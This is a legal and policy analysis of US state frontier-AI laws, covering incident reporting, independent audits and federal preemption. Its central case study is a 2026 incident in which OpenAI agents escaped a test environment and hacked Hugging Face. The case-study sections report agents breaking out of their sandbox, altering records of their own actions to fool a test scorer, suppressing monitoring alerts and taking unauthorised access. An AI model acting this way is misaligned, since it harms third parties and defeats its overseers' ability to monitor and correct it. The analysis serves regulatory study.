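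Public criticism is the other limit. Anyone can compare OpenAI's two documents, and the Future of Life Institute can mark a company down for missing thresholds. Critics can also point to Anthropic's framework, which the institute considers comparatively detailed, as evidence that a developer can commit to more. But a poor grade carries no penalty, and a company that makes no specific promises avoids the embarrassment of breaking them.

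A vague framework would be riskier for a company if someone else decided whether its measures were adequate. SB 53 leaves that judgment to a court, whereas the audits Illinois will require from 2028 would have an outside body make it every year.

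## The Hugging Face incident and the limits of incident reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly confirmed case of AI models attacking an uninvolved company from start to finish on their own. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents had been in force for more than six months, but California judged that it did not apply to this incident.

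Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence of events, mostly from OpenAI's own technical report:

- 11–13 July: The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected.
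- 19 July: An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence that its own AI agents are responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI says so publicly.

Accounts differ on who found the problem. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. In its November lawsuit, the state wrote that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack only after Hugging Face told it. Both accounts may be partly true, since Hugging Face's public notice came first and OpenAI's alert three days later pointed to the source. The date of discovery matters because the reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident.

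According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform and reported the intrusion to the police. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later said the intruder had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's models also got into four accounts on four other online services. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage seems to have been small.

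### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

An event is a critical safety incident under SB 53 if it fits any one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
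4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

All four assume that a frontier model was involved. That is likely here, given how fast training compute has grown.

The clause on weights does not cover the incident. Hugging Face reported access to datasets and credentials, and even if the intruder had copied the weights of a frontier model, the clause would not apply because nobody was injured as a result.

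The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the act lists under catastrophic risk. But the harm was far below the act's minimum for casualties or damage. A fall in a victim's share price could not make up the difference, because lost share value does not count as damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

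The clause on loss of control describes the event almost exactly, and the only reason it does not apply is that nobody was hurt. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments in September 2025 added "death or bodily injury" to the clauses on weights and loss of control. Without those words, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack to Cal OES by 4 August, 15 days after it found the evidence.

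Many readers seem to have missed the change. After the amendments, a press release from Senator Wiener's office on the California State Senate's website still gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) makes the opposite mistake. It includes the injury condition but lists only the first three clauses, omitting the only one that could apply when nobody is hurt.

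### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the deception clause might apply. They split the clause into three conditions and found each uncertain.

The first condition is deception of the developer. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An analysis of about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, published on 26 August by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, resolved much of that uncertainty. According to Forlini, the analysis found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. It also found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test by cheating, and that they altered records of their own actions to try to convince the test's automated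 scorer that they had solved the problems honestly.

This is deception in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI could argue that it falls outside the clause. The agents were trying to fool a test-scoring program, which is not obviously part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The state could reply that the program worked on OpenAI's behalf, and that the altered records would also have misled anyone monitoring the agents. The second point gives the state the stronger case.

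The next condition is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The models were being tested on their hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met because nobody designed the test to produce deception, let alone an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and that a small loss at one company falls far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. But the clause concerns what an event demonstrates, not how much harm it did. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack on a real company, conduct listed in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI did not know for a week. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". To satisfy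 a court, the state would still have to connect these facts to a foreseeable disaster of the statutory size.

Whether the deception clause covers the incident is therefore a closer call than most commentary suggests. Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the incident would not have triggered reporting in California, Illinois or New York, but that was on 27 July, a month before METR and Redwood published their findings. Covino and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it "likely" fell below the thresholds.

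*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported on 9 September that the state had also concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for a failure to report, so this settles the matter in practice unless the state changes its position.

Arnold and Llerena's more general objection is that the clause in SB 53 makes reporting depend on the results of an investigation that the report is supposed to start. A company often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or how much risk an event reveals, until it has investigated.

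Later events may fit the clause better. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to the state, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If agents did this by deception during ordinary work, only the condition about catastrophic risk would be in doubt. The public would not know whether OpenAI had reported it, because incident reports are confidential.

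### What a report would have added

Even if the law had applied, the state would have learned little from the required report, which only has to include a few basic facts. OpenAI's voluntary statement of 21 July already gave more information. OpenAI's technical report in August was 37 pages long, and the METR and Redwood analysis was 91. Both are public, whereas a report to Cal OES would have been confidential.

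A legal duty to report could still be useful. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than if the victim had noticed nothing. Arnold and Llerena add that voluntary disclosure puts the more open company at a disadvantage, because it attracts scrutiny that a secretive competitor avoids. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge whether the behaviour is likely to recur.

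Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, since SB 53 lets members of the public use the same form. But Cal OES is required to review only reports from developers, and Hugging Face did not know until 20 or 21 July that a frontier model from OpenAI was involved.

### The same event under the other rules

New York and Illinois would have reached the same result as California. Their laws define a critical safety incident the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena, and neither law was in force in July. New York's new office might be able to close the gap through a rule, for example by asking developers to report any loss of control that affects an outside organisation.

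The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, covers more incidents because signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. But it is unclear what counts as "serious", and it is doubtful whether the AI Act applies, since its duties concern models that a company has placed on the European market. The two models in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

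*SB 1047*, which failed, and the June 2025 version of the RAISE bill, which was changed before becoming law, defined incidents more broadly than the enacted laws. Both counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event was linked to an increased risk of critical harm.

The two bills worded that link slightly differently. The New York bill required evidence of risk, which an attack provides if it reveals a danger. Read literally, SB 1047 required the attack itself to increase the risk, so OpenAI could have argued that the danger existed before July and the attack only exposed it. A court would probably have rejected that reading, because it would have excluded many of the failures the clause was written to cover.

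| Rules | What makes an event reportable | Would the July attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the final RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Injury, a catastrophe, or deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not, though the deception clause is arguable |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the AI Act covers models in internal tests |
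| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A listed event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Probably |
| RAISE bill of June 2025 (replaced) | A listed event that gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Very probably |

Both bills kept a condition about risk, so a company could still have disputed whether an event qualified. Neither bill required proof of deception or an injured person.

### Wiener and OpenAI call for changes

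Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake and that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Comparing the two bills' reporting rules supports him. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, because its ban on using dangerous models made an exception for evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when they got out. Wiener also shares responsibility for the reporting gap, because the injury condition entered SB 53 through amendments to his own bill.

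OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. It asked for two:

- Developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while the models are still in training or evaluation.
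- Developers would need stronger cybersecurity throughout the development of a model, to stop it from getting around internal security controls.

OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well. It wouldn't cover an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring, because no third party is involved. It also wouldn't clearly cover an incident mentioned in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which an AI model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

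The emphasis on monitoring fits what went wrong, since OpenAI's systems had failed to alert the researchers running the test. But a duty to monitor only makes sure that the company knows about an incident, and outsiders would learn of it only if the company also had to report it.

Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, argues that the extra staff and technology required could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. It also says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

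The suspicion is reasonable, but whether it is right depends on who would have to comply. If the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt, and the companies paying for the monitoring would be OpenAI's biggest competitors. If they applied to every frontier developer, a small company with one very large training run would feel the cost much more than OpenAI would. Kimura himself thinks the rules could give OpenAI an advantage and still be necessary.

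### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena would make theft of a model's weights and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. More broadly, they want the duty to report to depend on whether an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An event would qualify if it was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security. Since nobody can foresee which events those will be, they would give a state agency limited power to revise the list of reportable events and to investigate serious cases.

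Covino and colleagues focus on models that companies use only internally. They propose a common standard for reporting the risks of these models, and fixed rules on what an incident report must contain, who receives it and when. State and federal agencies would also need more capacity to check what they receive.

The main objection to a wider reporting duty is that too many reports can hide the important ones, which is why Newsom's working group advised starting with a narrow definition. That concern has become more serious as agents misbehave more often. Platkin LLP's complaint cites press reports that companies were investigating thousands of possible attacks and similar events, and Cal OES could not read a detailed report on each one.

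Arnold and Llerena propose varying the reporting burden. A company could send a brief notice of a serious incident immediately and a full account later, and report lesser events in periodic, anonymised batches. They also warn against tying a report to a risk assessment that the law does not require, since a company could then avoid reporting by not doing the assessment. SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use have this weakness.

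Wider reporting would achieve little if the information stayed in one office. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what agencies may do with companies' internal-use assessments, arguing that the federal government is better placed to act on threats to national security.

### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

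The suit makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, even though in the weeks before the attack it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. The second claim is public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

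The state emphasises that the July attack was not isolated, because a nuisance claim is easier to win against a continuing danger than against a single past event. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists other attacks, including one on a foreign government database with sensitive health information and one in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own systems.

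According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These figures depend on what counts as losing control, and a minor lapse may count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. If none of the incidents hurt anyone, SB 53's clause on loss of control did not require OpenAI to report any of them.

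Covino and colleagues had suggested that Congress ask every developer how often its agents had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed. California needed a formal investigation to get a partial answer for one company, OpenAI. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

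OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, and said OpenAI would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general. His objection to OpenAI being singled out has some force, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, according to Constantin. But a company is still responsible for its own tests and public assurances, even if its competitors have the same problem.

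The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of money wrongly obtained, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is seeking damages too, but damages are not among the remedies listed in the complaint's title.

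The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants' penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it instead counted one violation per defendant for each person a misleading assurance reached, 100,000 people would bring the maximum total to $500 million.

### What the older laws can reach

The complaint's title page cites two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. Neither the title page nor the opening pages, where the state summarises its case, mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, because such a claim can rest on a breach of another law, but the remedies that Xinhua lists do not include SB 53's penalties.

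The reporting duty was an unlikely basis for the suit once the state had said the incident fell below the threshold. The duty to follow a published framework might have been a better basis, because the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But OpenAI's May 2026 framework was worded so vaguely that a breach would have been hard to prove.

Neither older law requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or depends on whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about any aspect of a business, while SB 53 bans only those about catastrophic risk and the company's framework. Under the older laws, a court can also order a company to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

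Bonta said the same principle applies to cars and toys: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." That is close to the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, but without that bill's guidance on how a court should judge a developer's precautions. The judge will have to decide, with very little precedent, what proper safeguards are for an AI test.

Older law is also a poor substitute for reporting. Bonta opened his investigation after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and OpenAI had come forward. If the agents had targeted a company with weaker defences, the state might not have learned of the incident.

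Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups, represented by Platkin LLP, sued the five developers that SB 53 almost certainly covers. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging.

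## Illinois and California add outside verification

SB 53 gives outsiders no routine way to check a company's work, and neither does New York's law. As a result, California needed a formal investigation to learn even part of what had gone wrong inside OpenAI. Illinois and California both moved to add outside checks in 2026. Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. California will approve expert bodies that companies can choose to hire, and in November Newsom's administration recommended making outside checks compulsory.

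### What Illinois shares with the other states

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) combines the definitions, safety framework and transparency report of SB 53 with a registration duty and penalties like those in New York's RAISE Act. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the foundation for a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". Lawmakers in Michigan (H.B. 4668) and Massachusetts (S. 2630) have also proposed frontier AI laws, but neither state has enacted one.

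The Illinois law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger, according to the enacted text published by the Illinois General Assembly. New York's law sets the same deadlines. Some accounts of the Illinois law instead give 15 days, which is California's deadline. In Illinois, ordinary reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can sue over breaches of the law.

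Illinois also made smaller changes. Large developers must publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should help researchers compare companies. They must renew their registration every year, not every two years as in New York. The law also stops local governments from regulating frontier models, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so Chicago couldn't pass a stricter ordinance.

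### The Illinois audit

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, misleading statements and redactions. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check, for example, whether the company reported an incident on time.

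The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, rather than testing whether the model is safe. The auditor should report a company that skips a test promised in its framework. But if the company runs the test, finds that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and releases the model because the framework allows it, the auditor could find that the company complied in full.

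The auditor's report must include:

- whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

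The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor can therefore judge whether the redactions were justified, which readers of the published versions can't do. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but a company could also use them to slow an audit and make it less thorough.

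Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials who ask for more are entitled only to a version with the redactions the act permits. The act also exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through litigation. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

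A bad finding has no automatic consequence, and the company doesn't have to accept the recommendations, withdraw a model or delay a release. However, failing to follow a framework is a violation, and the attorney general would have an outside expert's signed account of the failure. The bill text that the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate vote sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and lets only the attorney general seek them.

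Those penalties also apply to a company that doesn't hire an auditor. If a court counted each missed audit as one violation, a company that skipped three in a row would face at most $7 million in penalties ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the next two). A very rich company could afford that, although it would have to break the law openly every year.

The audit requirement stayed in the bill partly because lawmakers amended it to address objections. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* lists Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency among those with concerns. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

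### California's voluntary verifiers and its register

Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for approving "independent verification organizations". McNerney said in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. An earlier version would have set up a new commission, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final act gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

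The text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is mainly about risk, although CIO Dive describes the bill as a framework for assessing whether AI models comply with state law. An approved organisation must have shown expertise in assessing an AI model's dangers and choosing how to measure them, but it doesn't have to carry out compliance audits. California's approved bodies could therefore examine questions the Illinois auditor can ignore, such as whether a model helps people build weapons.

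An applicant must submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. As in Illinois, the company under assessment may pay, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an approval, taking into account misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Illinois has no equivalent process for disqualifying a bad auditor.

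No company has to hire one of these organisations. The act's main incentive to do so applies in lawsuits. If someone sues claiming that an AI model caused harm, the fact that an auditor has assessed the model under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

If a hospital sued a developer for negligence after a model broke into its computers, the developer could present an audit as evidence of reasonable care. The hospital could reply that the auditor never tested whether the model could hack on its own, or that the developer ignored the auditor's advice, and the court could still rule against the developer. Courts already treat compliance with industry standards much the same way, so the clause gives companies little new reason to pay for an audit.

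The other bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of auditors who check AI systems against state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An early draft reproduced by LegiPlex covered only audits that state law requires an independent outsider to perform. Under that definition, the register would not affect frontier safety for now, because the legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 53. It would start to matter for frontier developers if California required them to be audited.

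### What Newsom asked for and what his administration recommended

On 18 September, nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an executive order that went further. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and to AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

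The order required the Government Operations Agency to advise by 16 November on four possible changes to the law. The governor published the results on 18 November. The agency had consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation.

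| What the order asked about in September | What the governor's office announced in November |
|---|---|
| Placing approved verification organisations inside large frontier developers for periodic audits and evaluations | Compulsory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment; on-site auditors are not among the headline proposals |
| Independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that a verification organisation finds adequate | Baseline standards set by the state, which all AI companies must follow |
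| A "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works | Verified plans for shutting models down, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Reporting of a range of loss-of-control incidents | Wider incident reporting |
| Nothing on recursive self-improvement | Power to cap its development and use |

The biggest change between September and November is who sets the standards. The order asked about checking companies' documents against standards that a private verification organisation considered adequate. Under the November proposal, the state would write the minimum standards itself, so a company could fail even if it had kept every promise in its framework. The announcement also applies the standards to "all AI companies", far more than the handful of developers covered by SB 53's heaviest duties. It's not clear whether the administration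 means that literally.

Continuous testing would also address a weakness in the Illinois audit, which happens only once a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and published a new framework in May, so a yearly auditor could easily have arrived after OpenAI had replaced the disputed text. An auditor working alongside the developer could raise the problem before the release.

None of the November proposals is law, and most would need a vote of the legislature. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so they will also need the support of the next governor. The order has already shortened the deadlines in the two new acts. The Government Operations Agency must publish its rules for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and complete its first task under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027. A new governor could withdraw the order, which would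 restore the original deadlines.

### The arguments over audits

The basic argument for audits is that companies should not assess themselves. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but this overstates the act, which gives officials no right to see the evidence behind those claims. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

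In the Codex dispute, an auditor could have asked for the internal Safeguards Report, which the Midas Project never saw, and any record of how OpenAI had interpreted the disputed line. The audit report would have included a view on whether the company had complied. Even if that view was wrong, the attorney general and the public would have had more information than two conflicting interpretations of a table.

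Few organisations understand both auditing and frontier AI. Accounting firms know how to examine a company's controls but have less experience with dangerous AI capabilities, and the small groups that test models have seldom audited a large company. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, also points out that a technology with so many uses is difficult to audit.

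The shortage of auditors is a better argument for a delay than for having no audits. Illinois needs auditors for perhaps five companies, and it has given them until 2028. A legal requirement also gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people that voluntary demand wouldn't. But Illinois left out a useful safeguard from the EU Code, an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, so a company that couldn't find an auditor would break the law.

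Johnson reports that evaluators work for the companies whose systems they audit, which creates conflicts of interest. Illinois bans tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, which prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a milder one the next year. An auditor with only five possible clients has a strong reason to keep each of them.

Financial auditing has the same problem, and Congress tightened its rules in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. Federal law now bars auditors of public companies from selling those companies many consulting services and requires a new lead partner every five years. The Illinois act requires no rotation and doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a group could audit a developer that also pays it to test models.

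California's power to withdraw approval should discourage verification organisations from being too lenient. According to Johnson, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators. The evaluators' support is encouraging, although established evaluators may also benefit from standards that keep out new competitors.

Even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of the revenue of a company just over the $500 million threshold. Duplicate audits could become a bigger burden if each state required its own. SB 813 tells the agency to let companies reuse similar audits where practicable. Illinois lets a company meet its requirements by following a federal standard that the state's emergency management agency has recognised, but only if that standard also requires an equivalent independent audit.

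Outside verification also creates a security risk, since anyone who sees unreleased safety tests could leak them. This is a reasonable argument for on-site review, which Illinois allows, and for embedded auditors, who could work with the evidence without taking it out of the building.

An Illinois auditor can check whether OpenAI applied "appropriate safety mitigations", the phrase in its May 2026 framework, but the act provides no standard for what is appropriate. More auditors and stricter rules on conflicts of interest wouldn't solve this problem. Audits could therefore strengthen the incentive to make vague promises that SB 53 already creates.

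The duty to assess internal controls helps a little, because it applies however vague the framework is. An auditor could report, for example, that nobody had the authority to stop a release. But the act doesn't ask the auditor to identify passages that are too vague to check, as the audit requirement removed from SB 53 would have done. Adding that task would be an easy improvement. A fuller solution is a minimum standard that companies don't write themselves, which California's administration proposed in November.

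## Federal preemption and constitutional challenges

The state AI laws already enacted may be overridden or struck down, and so may the minimum standards that Newsom's administration proposed in November, if California's legislature adopts them. Under federal preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject. A president can't preempt state law by order alone, so opponents of state AI laws need either an act of Congress or a court ruling that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

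### Attempts to block state laws without replacing them

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. The Senate struck the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, eight days before legislators added transparency requirements to SB 53. Republicans then tried to attach a similar block to the annual defence bill and gave up in early December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial".

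On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that used the powers he had without Congress:

- A new AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department would challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to the task force.
- States with such laws could lose part of their share of a $42 billion federal broadband programme.

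The order directed Commerce to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and an opponent could try to argue that SB 53 is one. The only state law the order named was Colorado's (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The funding threat is legally doubtful because the Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and Congress created the broadband money to connect people to the internet.

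In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" and keep states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all regulate developers, so none of them would fall under these exceptions.

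### Which state laws the Justice Department has challenged

The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The state AI laws it has opposed in court deal with other subjects, and both times it became involved after xAI had already sued.

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI-assisted decisions that disfavour people in protected groups. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The department argued that the law itself forced companies to discriminate and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado had already repealed the law by July, when Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported on a federal proposal that still used it as an example.

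The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. In August the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view without making it a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

The equal protection argument has no obvious use against the frontier laws, which don't regulate how AI treats different groups. xAI made two other arguments against Colorado that could apply to them, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The first is that the state was regulating companies elsewhere and burdening interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other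 states. The second is that key terms were too vague. New York is the most exposed to this argument, because it can seek up to $3 million for a repeated failure to describe a framework "in detail" and has not yet defined the phrase.

### What the bills before Congress would put in place of the state laws

By June 2026 the debate in Congress had moved from blocking state laws to replacing them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written because the institute wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

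According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the frontier part of that draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) takes much of its language from the state laws, including New York's ownership disclosure provisions and Illinois's audit provisions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system.

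| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, with a higher tier above $5 billion and at $10 billion |
| Content of the safety framework | The company decides what to say on ten topics | Commerce sets minimum requirements |
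| Outside checks | None required | Yearly compliance audit; the top tier also needs a licensed assessor |
| Loss of control or theft of weights that hurts nobody | Not reportable as such | Reportable within 72 hours |
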